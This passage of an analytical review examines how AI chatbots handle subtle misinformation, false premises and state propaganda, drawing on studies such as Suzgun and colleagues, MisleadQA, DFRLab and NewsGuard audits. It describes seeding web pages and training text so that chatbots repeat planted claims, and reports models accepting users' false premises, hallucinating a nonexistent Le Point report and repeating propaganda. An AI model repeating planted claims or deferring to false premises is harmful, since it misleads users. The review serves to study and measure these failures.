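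The studies also used different questions. The EBU's list included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which has no single correct answer, and questions about stories that were changing quickly. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup. The broadcasters also told the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own output where possible, which added another way for an answer to fail. The EBU results are also older. ChatGPT was then running GPT-4o, and the share of answers to the BBC's own questions that had a significant problem had already fallen from 51 to 37 per cent since the previous round.

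Forum AI's figures depend on AI graders, which the company adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86 per cent of the time. Many of the errors the graders caught were small, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that Anthropic would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

Chatbots rank differently from test to test. Forum AI found factual errors in 9 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, 25 per cent of Gemini's, 41 per cent of Claude's and 43 per cent of Grok's. In the BBC test Grok 4 came second and GPT-5 fifth, and in Full Fact's trial Grok appears in 23 of the 33 entries from before publication. Forum AI tested GPT-5.5, a newer version than the one in the BBC test, which explains some of the difference. But a chatbot can also be good at finding one detail and poor at writing several paragraphs without a mistake, so a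 high score on short questions is weak evidence that a long answer is free of errors.

### Tests later in 2026

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and newer tests give a mixed picture. On foreign propaganda the results were fairly good. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that in August popular chatbots mostly debunked the false claims and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. (A later section deals with sources that propagandists plant for chatbots to find.)

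Chatbots had more trouble with practical questions about voting. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools in October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR, reports that 13.9 per cent of answers were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 per cent of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline or election day. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave voters incomplete and inconsistent answers.

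Error rates again varied widely by chatbot. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer out of three, Copilot in one out of four and ChatGPT in one out of ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings. Voters ask the same questions at each election, but dates and procedures change, so answers based on old training text can be wrong. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late.

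## Misinformation that is mostly true

The questions in the BBC test described each event correctly, but people often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false premise in about 13. The mistake may be the user's own or come from a post or headline that is nearly right.

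Mostly true misinformation differs from plain fabrication, which has little or no truth in it. If a report says nine people died in an avalanche that never happened, a search should find nothing reliable to support it. But if the avalanche was real and the report confuses the victims with the survivors, a search will find many pages that agree with nearly all of it.

The table gives one example of each of six subtle forms of misinformation. The examples about Jesse Jackson, Project 2025 and the avalanche come from Suzgun and colleagues. The festival crowd example comes from *MMMMM* (2026), a classification of misleading posts, and the news preview example comes from *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The example about the minister is invented.

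| Form | Example | What is true | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | A question asks for the birth name of Jesse Jackson Jr., "who has died at 84" | Jesse Jackson, the civil rights leader, died at 84 | Jesse Jackson Jr. is his son, who is alive |
| True figure, wrong source | The Heritage Foundation reports that 53% of Project 2025 is under way or complete | A group did report 53% | It was the Center for Progressive Reform |
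| True description, wrong group | The six avalanche survivors were friends and mountain guides | The description fits the nine victims | It does not describe the survivors |
| Old footage, new caption | A post presents a photo of a festival crowd as a political rally | The photo is genuine | The event and the date |
| Selective quotation | A minister says "We will raise the tax if the deficit grows", and a post quotes "We will raise the tax" | The minister said those words | The condition is missing |
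| Half-truth by omission | A news preview shows a crackdown on illegal activity | The crackdown took place | The full article stresses public concern that it was too aggressive and hit ordinary immigrants |

These forms overlap. For example, a question that credits a figure to the wrong source also has a false premise. Selective quotation and omission are the hardest to prove wrong, because every atomic claim in them may be true. The minister did say "We will raise the tax", so a fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find no error.

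### The amplification argument

There is a plausible argument that nearly true claims amplify hallucination:

1. A language model favours whatever is plausible in its context.
2. A subtle falsehood leaves most of the context true, so the whole remains plausible.
3. A search based on that context returns genuine pages on the right topic.
4. The answer therefore repeats the falsehood, with real citations around it.

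"Amplify" can make a weak or a strong claim here. The weak claim is that changing one detail of a question makes a model give wrong answers where it would otherwise have been right. The strong claim is that a subtle falsehood does this more often than a crude one. There is good evidence for the weak claim but very little on the strong one.

### One altered detail

Suzgun and colleagues tested the weak claim in February 2026, alongside their main evaluation. Over four days they took questions about BBC stories for the US and Canada and had Gemini 3 Flash alter one fact in each. They put 100 altered questions to each of four chatbots. Every question had six options, and the last let the chatbot decline.

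On unaltered questions, the four models scored between 88 and 96 per cent. On altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro scored 55 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 46 per cent and GPT-5 scored 19 per cent. Random guessing would score about 17 per cent. GPT-5 did badly on all four days, scoring between 12 and 28 per cent.

One altered question was about Project 2025, a conservative policy plan that the Heritage Foundation published. Models had to pick the percentage of the plan's policies that, according to the Heritage Foundation, the White House had started or completed. The right choice was "Insufficient information to answer", because the BBC article credited its figure of 53 per cent to the Center for Progressive Reform. But a model that searches for the topic will find "53%" next to "Project 2025", and that figure is the first option. The false attribution also looks natural,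 since an organisation might well track its own plan.

Another question was about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe in California. Its wording correctly included the deaths of all nine missing people, but it then asked who, according to the sheriff, made up "the group of six survivors". The article described the victims, and one answer option, six friends and three mountain guides, matched that description. A model that looked for the closest match would therefore choose it.

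That option describes nine people, but the question asked about six. Each of the other four descriptions also adds up to nine, so a model could have rejected all five by addition, without searching. True details around a falsehood can make it more convincing, but here they also contained the evidence against it.

### Why flagging an error isn't enough

Suzgun and colleagues also counted how often each model explicitly flagged or corrected the false premise. The model that did this most often did not get the most answers right.

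| Model | Flagged the false premise | Right answer | Flagged it but answered wrongly | Answered rightly without flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% | At least 25% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% | At least 32% | – |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% | – | At least 11% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% | At least 17% | – |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Claude flagged 78 premises but got only 46 questions right, so at least 32 times it flagged the error and still chose a wrong option. Grok answered 70 questions correctly but flagged only 59 premises, so it gave at least 11 right answers without flagging the error.

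Noticing an error in a question and answering correctly are separate tasks. A model can flag the error by comparing the question with what it has found, but to answer correctly it has to find the true fact or recognise that none of the options fits, and then choose accordingly. Claude often flagged the error but still answered incorrectly. Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's results to its strong search, which often found correct information even when the model did not recognise that the question was misleading.

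The scoring complicates this explanation. Suzgun and colleagues write that a correct response either rejects the false premise or recovers the true facts, but in their chart of the results they count a response as correct only if the model abstains. Suppose a model explains that the 53 per cent figure comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, and then chooses "53%". Its answer would be scored as wrong even though it identified the error and recovered the true facts. In a conversation, that reply would be more useful than "Insufficient information to answer". Claude's 46 per cent may therefore understate how often its replies would have helped a user, while some of Grok's answers scored as correct would have left the user's mistake uncorrected.

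GPT-5 gave Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name as "Jesse Louis Jackson Jr.", cited Wikipedia and chose the option "Jesse Louis Jackson". The name is right and the cited page supports it. But the reply does not mention that Jackson Jr. is alive, so a user who had confused him with his father would still believe that the son was dead.

Suzgun and colleagues report that GPT-5 accepted false premises 64 per cent of the time, but this figure is the share of premises it did not flag. By the same measure Grok accepted 41 per cent, although it got at least 11 of those 41 questions right, so "did not flag" is a safer description than "accepted".

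### Agreeing with facts and agreeing with opinions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, usually by endorsing an opinion the user has stated. The altered news questions contain no opinion and no hint of the answer the user wants. The model takes the user's account of events as given and looks for details that fit it, which Suzgun and colleagues call sycophancy at the level of retrieval. A model that has learned to disagree with opinions may still fail to check whether a sheriff was describing victims or survivors. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction, arguing that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are not interchangeable.

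Pressure from the user makes models less likely to challenge false claims. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and worded a query about each in five ways, ranging from a neutral question about whether the claim was true to a demand for an article with evidence for it. Models that reasoned before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge between 26 and 42 per cent of the false claims overall, and between 37 and 70 per cent under the strongest wording.

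A model that writes a one-sided article on demand may just be following instructions, so the strongest wording doesn't test belief alone. Still, the rise began with weaker wording. Reasoning helped only a little, raising overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. It also made the models less likely to give a neutral reply, and a larger share of their wrong answers were firm.

### What the low scores do not settle

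The news experiment covered one language and four days of stories, and a program wrote the alterations. People's honest mistakes may be easier or harder to catch. Suzgun and colleagues describe the results as suggestive, not as a measure of everyday performance. With 100 questions per model, each score has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. The gap between Grok and GPT-5 is far too large to be chance, but the gap between Gemini and Claude could be.

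A more serious problem is that declining was always the right answer. A program that chose the last option every time would have scored 100 per cent. The unaltered questions had five options and no way to decline, so the experiment cannot show how often a model would have declined needlessly. Grok may have led partly because it was more likely to decline.

No one seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models, but Wang, Shwartz and Gonen make the missing comparison by testing models on both true and false premises. Gemini 3 Flash, using web search, rejected 93.7 per cent of the false premises in a set of artificial questions built from a database of facts, but accepted only 76.3 per cent of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96 per cent of the false premises but accepted only 31 per cent of the true ones.

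Their estimate that 13 in 100 questions have a false premise shows what this would mean in use. If each question had one premise and the model did as well as it did on the artificial set, it would catch about 12 of the 13 false premises:

13 × 0.937 ≈ 12

It would also dispute about 21 of the 87 true ones:

87 × (1 − 0.763) ≈ 21

Nearly two thirds of the model's objections would be mistaken. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found that, across almost all the methods and models they tried, methods that caught more false premises also rejected more true ones. When they weighted the results by their estimate that 13 per cent of questions contain a false premise, simply asking the model to answer the question did best. That estimate comes from only 100 questions, and they expect false premises to be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where extra suspicion would be more useful.

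### Testing the premises

When models answer questions, they favour what is plausible in context. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate Testing Reasoning Against Priors*, Hu, Tong and colleagues describe hallucination as a mismatch between the answer the question supports and the one familiar associations suggest. Their test pairs a tempting association with a decisive detail that supports a different answer. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) gave models hints that were true but misleading, and the models' answers matched the hint up to 77 per cent of the time.

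Whether a model accepts a plausible premise depends partly on whether the user asks it to answer a question or to check the premise. The tendency to accept reverses when the task is to check. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rejected 69 per cent of the true premises about cancer that it was asked to check.

The second premise, that most of the context stays true, holds by definition, but whether this makes the falsehood more dangerous is uncertain. True details make a question sound reasonable, but they also help a search engine find the article that would correct the falsehood. Testing the strong claim would require varying the share of a question that is true, and none of these experiments did that.

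There is better evidence about what happens after a search. In the main BBC evaluation, about a third of errors came from pages that covered the right topic but gave different details. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, examined how such pages mislead. One of their questions asks for the minimum wage in California on 1 January 2015. They gave models one of two misleading passages:

- a true passage that states the wage for 2016
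- a false passage that states the 2016 wage as if it were the wage for 2015

The false passage is subtly wrong because it attaches a true figure to the wrong year. Both passages point to the same wrong answer, so the researchers could compare their effects on the same question. They built 959 such questions by changing the year, place or subject, and for each model looked only at the questions it had answered correctly without a passage.

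| What the model was given | Share of answers that switched to the wrong one |
|---|---|
| True passage about something else | 29.3% |
| False passage | 75.4% |
| True passage about something else, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False passage, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

When the models also had the correct page, a page about the wrong year did almost no harm, but a false page still did. The models gave the wrong answer 38.1 per cent of the time when the false page came first, compared with 3.9 per cent when the correct page did. A false page at the top of search results might therefore outweigh a correct one below it. But the first page in this test was also the one closest to the question, so either its order or its closeness could explain the result.

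One model, OLMo-2 13B, raised the average to 29.3 per cent because the true passage misled it 72.8 per cent of the time. The other five averaged 20.6 per cent. All six were fairly small models with public weights, and none reasoned before answering, so larger commercial systems may do better. The true passages misled models most often, 73.6 per cent of the time, when they were about a different person or thing with the same name, which is similar to the confusion between the two Jesse Jacksons. However, the same-name questions also came from a different collection from the rest, which may explain part of the difference.

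Again, the models sometimes answered wrongly even when they could recognise that a passage did not apply. In a separate request, they judged only 62.4 per cent of the true but irrelevant passages to be inapplicable, and in 20.3 per cent of those cases they had still given the wrong answer. Wang, Chu and colleagues then told the models to use only passages that applied and otherwise to abstain. This cut the wrong answers from true passages by about half, to 15.1 per cent, but right answers fell from 56.8 to 7.0 per cent because the models abstained on most questions.

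GPT-5's answer about Jesse Jackson Jr. fits the argument's conclusion that the falsehood ends up among real citations. Suzgun and colleagues do not report how often this happened across the altered questions. It was probably common, since GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8 per cent of its answers in the main evaluation. A link to a real page therefore does little to show whether the question itself was sound.

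The weak version of the argument therefore holds for the models that researchers have tested. Supporting the strong version would require an experiment that gives the same models both subtle and crude falsehoods about the same events. The *MisleadQA* results show only that a subtle falsehood does more damage than a true statement about something else.

### Omissions and miscaptioned pictures

When a post misleads by omission, no sentence in it is false, so a model has to work out what is missing. Li and colleagues tested whether models could do this with 1,000 news previews, each a headline with a picture. They also gave the models the full articles. Half of the previews were misleading when compared with their articles.

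| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 76% | 19% |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning catches more misleading previews but raises more false alarms holds only for the small model. With reasoning, the large model caught no more misleading previews and raised nearly five times as many false alarms. A model seems to need to be good at judging which omissions matter, and reasoning at length did not provide that ability.

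Real previews are probably harder to judge. Li and colleagues kept only cases on which two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, agreed, which removed the borderline ones. A chatbot that has seen only the preview would also have nothing to compare it with. Comparison can be difficult even with both texts. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with parts removed, and even the leading models of the time struggled to list the missing parts.

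Models can also produce half-truths themselves. Sathyanathan and colleagues examined 240 responses in which two models had supported false claims. In 43 per cent, the models' written reasoning showed them choosing favourable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misstating facts.

Old pictures with new captions pose a similar problem. *MiD-VLM* (2026) explains that the picture and the caption may each look plausible alone, so the mismatch is visible only when the two are compared. A tool that looks for signs of editing will find none, because the picture is authentic. The Glasgow fire in Full Fact's trial was an example.

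Tests of this ability need careful design, because a model may be able to score well without comparing the caption with the picture. *NepOOC-M* (2026), which covers captions in Nepali and English, found that the text alone was often enough to identify the misleading pairs, largely because of how the test was built. Questions can also contain a false premise about a picture, and *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that models able to read images struggled to recognise such questions.

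### Can readers spot misinformation written by a model?

If chatbots miss subtle falsehoods, readers have to catch them. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023), an early study, suggested that readers would find this harder when a model had written the text. Chen and Shu asked ten people to label news items as factual or not. The false items were either human-written stories from a fact-checking site or texts by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

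| False items | Share that readers identified |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 40.7% |
| The same kind of story, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 38.4% |
| The same kind of story, rewritten by ChatGPT to be more convincing | 24.2% |
| News that ChatGPT had hallucinated | 9.6% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference. The large drop came when Chen and Shu told ChatGPT to make the story more convincing, in a serious, calm and informative style. Their survey from the same year, *Combating Misinformation in the Age of LLMs*, helps explain why. Fake news had tended to use informal and sensational language, which both readers and early detection programs could take as a warning, and the rewriting removed that language. The errors in the hallucinated stories were in names, dates and figures, which no reader could judge from style.

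The result is now mostly of historical interest. It came from only ten readers, whose scores on the human-written stories ranged from 29 to 56 per cent. The scores also covered only false items, so a reader who called everything false would have scored 100 per cent.

*Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 918 judgements from 154 people, who rated how genuine short news texts seemed and whether a person or a machine had written them. The study found no significant difference between human and AI texts on either scale. This suggests that readers treat the two alike, which is a weaker claim than the 2023 one that model-written text is harder to recognise as misleading. A study of this size could have missed a modest difference.

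Loth and colleagues infer that detection becomes less reliable as models improve, because readers found GPT-4's texts the most human. On a scale from 0 for human to 1 for machine, GPT-4 scored 0.20 and the next most human-sounding model scored 0.44. But GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4, scored 0.47, so the ratings show no steady trend. All the models in the study are now old, so it offers no direct evidence about how convincing current models are.

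## False claims planted where chatbots search

Researchers wrote the false details in the tests above, but on the open web anyone can publish a false page and wait for a chatbot to find it. Germain, a BBC technology journalist, did this in early 2026 to show how easy it was, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools began telling users that he was "really, really good at eating hot dogs". *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses the stunt, but the claim probably came from a web search rather than their training data, since new training text takes months to reach a finished model.

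Presumably nobody else had written about Germain and hot dogs, so his page had no competition. A data void is a topic on which a search finds few or no reliable pages, so unreliable ones dominate. Some voids are ordinary gaps in news coverage, but an invented event also creates one, because no reliable outlet writes about it until somebody debunks it.

Companies use the same trick to sell things. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes how AI answers about a medical product relied on a fake study the company had put online, and how financial advice came from sponsored content.

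### Three routes into an answer

A planted claim can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training text or through a search. Pages that imitate a trusted outlet arrive by the same routes, but they are a separate problem because they defeat the obvious defence of preferring trusted sources.

The most direct evidence about training text comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which many developers take training text, and found that it had saved one article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, at least 17 times in 2023. When the researchers gave the article's opening sentence to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained Meta model with a December 2023 cutoff, the model continued the article almost word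 for word.

This shows that the model had memorised the article, which is different from a chatbot presenting the article's claims as true. Many planted pages also seem not to have been memorised. Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, but the same method reproduced none of their content. Pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, were mostly empty in the archive because they load their text with code that the archive's crawler does not run. DFRLab concludes that the success of such planting often depends on chance.

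DFRLab also warns that only a full retraining can remove harmful content once a model has learned it, whereas a developer can block a bad site from search at any time. The contrast is useful but overstated, because later training does remove some falsehoods learned in pretraining. Developers can also filter the text before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded sites under EU sanctions and others listed as known disinformation sources.

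State media can shape the text models are trained on without planting claims for chatbots to find. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, show in six studies that government control of the media already affects what models write. For example, models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English.

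There is more evidence about search, because chatbots often list the pages they use. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, investigated how chatbots surface Russian state media by asking them neutral, biased and malicious questions in five languages about five topics related to the war in Ukraine. Joseph Bodnar, a researcher at the institute, says in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026) that about one in five queries returned a citation of Russian state media, and that the share rose as the questions became more biased. A citation alone does not show that the answer was false, since a chatbot can cite a page to contradict it.

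In a study by the British think tank Demos, Gemini and other models cited an EU-sanctioned outlet for claims including one that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products (Euronews, 2026). Demos also sees signs that states could use "generative engine optimisation", a growing industry that helps clients influence what chatbots find and repeat.

The evidence on imitation consists of individual cases. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* reports that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes in an August 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. How often this happens is unknown.

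### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that launched in April 2022, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Counts of its sites range from about 150 to more than 190. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the network covers 49 countries and has spread at least 207 false claims. Most of its content is copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

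The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. It argued that the articles were meant for chatbots rather than people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, had suggested the strategy at a conference there, saying that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". NewsGuard had already tested chatbots on stories that Dougan created, as Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) reported.

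In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's claims about a third of the time. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute both the figure and the explanation for it. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or how it scored the answers, that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation.

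In their own test on 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. They ran each prompt eight times on each chatbot, four times from Manchester and four from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support the false claim.

All 34 citations came from narrow prompts. Five of the 13 prompts were NewsGuard's, and five more copied details that appeared only in Pravda stories. No chatbot cited Pravda in response to the other three, which concerned false claims that reputable media had widely debunked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network when nothing better is available, and that its attempts at grooming have contributed little to these citations.

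The average is low, but the chatbots differed widely. Copilot gave 104 of the answers and nearly all of the citations, so about a third of its answers cited the network. The Decoder, citing a later NewsGuard audit, reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and turned to the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. The April test shows that this change was still incomplete. The move to VK also suggests that blocking websites has limits, since the same stories can reappear at another address.

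Data voids and deliberate targeting can both be at work. Flooding the web with a story to get chatbots to repeat it will work best where no reliable outlet has covered the subject, so a successful campaign would also produce citations confined to narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids deliberately. Lawfare describes a middle case, in which the Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads its stories through so many outlets that they eventually turn up in search results. Chatbots then repeat the stories even if nobody aimed them at chatbots.

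The test provides better evidence of how much users are exposed to such claims. The network's pages are likely to appear only when someone asks a specific question about a poorly covered subject. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, reached a similar result with an automated audit of five prominent models. They found much lower rates of Kremlin-aligned answers and citations than earlier small studies had suggested, especially for questions that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

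FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) seems to contradict this. The Washington think tank reports that major AI platforms cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. But it counts sources aligned with the interests of any US adversary, a much wider category than Kremlin narratives, and it measures citations rather than false statements. FDD also gives an ordinary reason for data voids: 71 per cent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages.

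None of these studies can show how the Pravda network has affected training text. DFRLab found only 37 of the network's English articles in Common Crawl, an important web archive, in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. That is about 0.002 per cent of the two billion items in one monthly crawl, although it could matter on subjects that few other pages cover. The Llama model in DFRLab's test is too old to have learned most of this material, and there is so far no direct evidence that these pages have changed a model's answers.

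### When reliable pages exist

AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to Huo's account of a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich. This is what one would expect if data voids matter, regardless of who fills them.

Wack and colleagues also examined whether fact checks help models reject false claims. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* covers 2,268 responses from four leading models to 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81 per cent of responses and repeated it in 3 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent would have left a user unsure whether the claim was true.

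When at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked a claim, the models rejected it 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others. These averages also show how few of the fabrications had received a fact check. If the share is f, then

0.93f + 0.76(1 − f) = 0.81

which gives f ≈ 0.29, or roughly 18 of the 63.

The effect seems to work through training text, because the models echoed the specific vocabulary of corrections that had appeared before their training ended. Wack and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. Some of the 17-point gap may also come from wider coverage, since fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other outlets may have examined too. A correction that works through training can't help in the first days of a rumour, because it has to wait for the next model. In Full Fact's trial, by contrast, the chatbots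 had to find new fact checks through search.

### NewsGuard's audits from 2024 to 2026

NewsGuard has run the longest series of tests of how chatbots handle false news claims. In a typical round, its analysts choose ten false claims circulating online and write three prompts about each. One is a neutral question about the claim, one is worded as if the claim were true, and one is written like a request from someone trying to make the chatbot produce misinformation. An answer counts as false if it repeats the claim.

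NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. The last column of the table gives false answers as a share of all answers, excluding refusals.

| Round | False | No answer | Debunked | False, as a share of actual answers |
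|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

For August 2024 the calculation is 18/(100 − 31) ≈ 26 per cent. The share of false replies among actual answers therefore rose by about a third, from about 26 to 35 per cent, rather than doubling. Correct debunks also became more common. NewsGuard (2025) notes that a broader failure rate, which counts both refusals and false answers, fell from 49 to 35 per cent.

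Answering more prompts was not necessarily an improvement. Since August 2024, the share of prompts the chatbots answered has risen by 31 percentage points, and the share that got false answers has risen by 17 points. If the two rounds were equally hard, more than half of the extra answers were false. Under the rule for when to abstain, with one point lost for each false answer, the average net score would have fallen from 33 to 30.

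The months between show how unstable these figures are. Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) reported 94 false answers out of 330 for June, or 28 per cent. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) then reported 20 per cent, and a month later the rate was 35 per cent. Each round uses a new set of only ten claims, so two or three hard ones can move the average several points. This is a more likely explanation for the jump than the chatbots getting that much worse in a month. From August 2024 to July 2025, the rate of false answers barely rose, and excluding non-responses it fell from 26 to 21 per cent.

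Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each is based on about 30 answers. Gemini's rate rose from 7 to 17 per cent over the year, an increase of only three false answers, from two to five. Inflection's 57 per cent and Perplexity's 47 per cent in August 2025 are high enough to suggest a real problem with those claims.

NewsGuard also makes the test deliberately hard. All the claims are false, NewsGuard picks them because they are spreading, and a third of the prompts come from someone trying to get a false answer. A chatbot that called every claim false would score perfectly. The audits therefore measure how well chatbots resist current hoaxes, not how often they get ordinary news questions wrong. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) used claims from the Pravda network, and chatbots repeated them or failed to answer 24 per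 cent of the time.

NewsGuard continued the series in 2026 but published it less often. In January, eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested eleven chatbots on ten claims again in May, but the public announcement of that edition gives no overall percentage. The January figure is lower than that of August 2025 and about level with that of June 2025, so the series does not show chatbots getting steadily better or worse.

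### The NPR test of July 2026

NPR and NewsGuard worked together on a test of both chatbots and search engines. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one worded as if the story were true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. They also collected the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo show above their results.

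NPR scored each AI answer by asking whether it opened with a correct reply or challenge, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, and one that met none was a complete failure. NPR labelled anything in between "muddled" and counted that as a kind of failure too.

Chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview pointed out the false premise, and Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. Most models did much worse on Suzgun and colleagues' altered news questions, but a swapped detail is harder to catch than a prominent false claim that others have already disputed.

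Meta AI did worse on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had gone to France for medical treatment in 2025 had stayed there illegally. It attributed the claim to a report by the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated it. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but of limited use to someone who must first scroll through several paragraphs of disinformation. Even with the caveat, citing a nonexistent *Le Point* report was a hallucination.

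To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the narrative at all. A search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard favors search engines, since one good link is enough even if the user never opens it, but the chatbots still failed less often. Huo also reports that chatbots and search engines cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used the pages. Claude was a partial exception, as such sources appeared more often in the answers where it failed.

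AI summaries debunked most of the narratives, but they left narratives unchallenged more often than search links did. Google's summaries did this least often, Bing's did it most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The products are hard to compare because they did not show summaries for the same questions. Google showed one for 27 of the 30, and Bing for fewer than half.

Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection is somewhat persuasive for muddled answers, but the comparison with search did not count those against the AI tools. The second is fair, and it applies to every test in this section. Testing fifteen narratives can show how a system handles state propaganda when someone asks about it, but not how often people ask.

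These results also conflict less with Wack and colleagues' than they first appear to. In the NPR test, about 25 per cent of chatbot answers did not clearly debunk the false claims, and Wack and colleagues found that 19 per cent of responses did not clearly reject the disinformation. Their figure of 3 per cent covers only responses that repeated it. Much of the difference between alarming and reassuring reports comes from how they count answers that neither repeat a false claim nor clearly reject it.

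### Mandarin, English and Chinese chatbots

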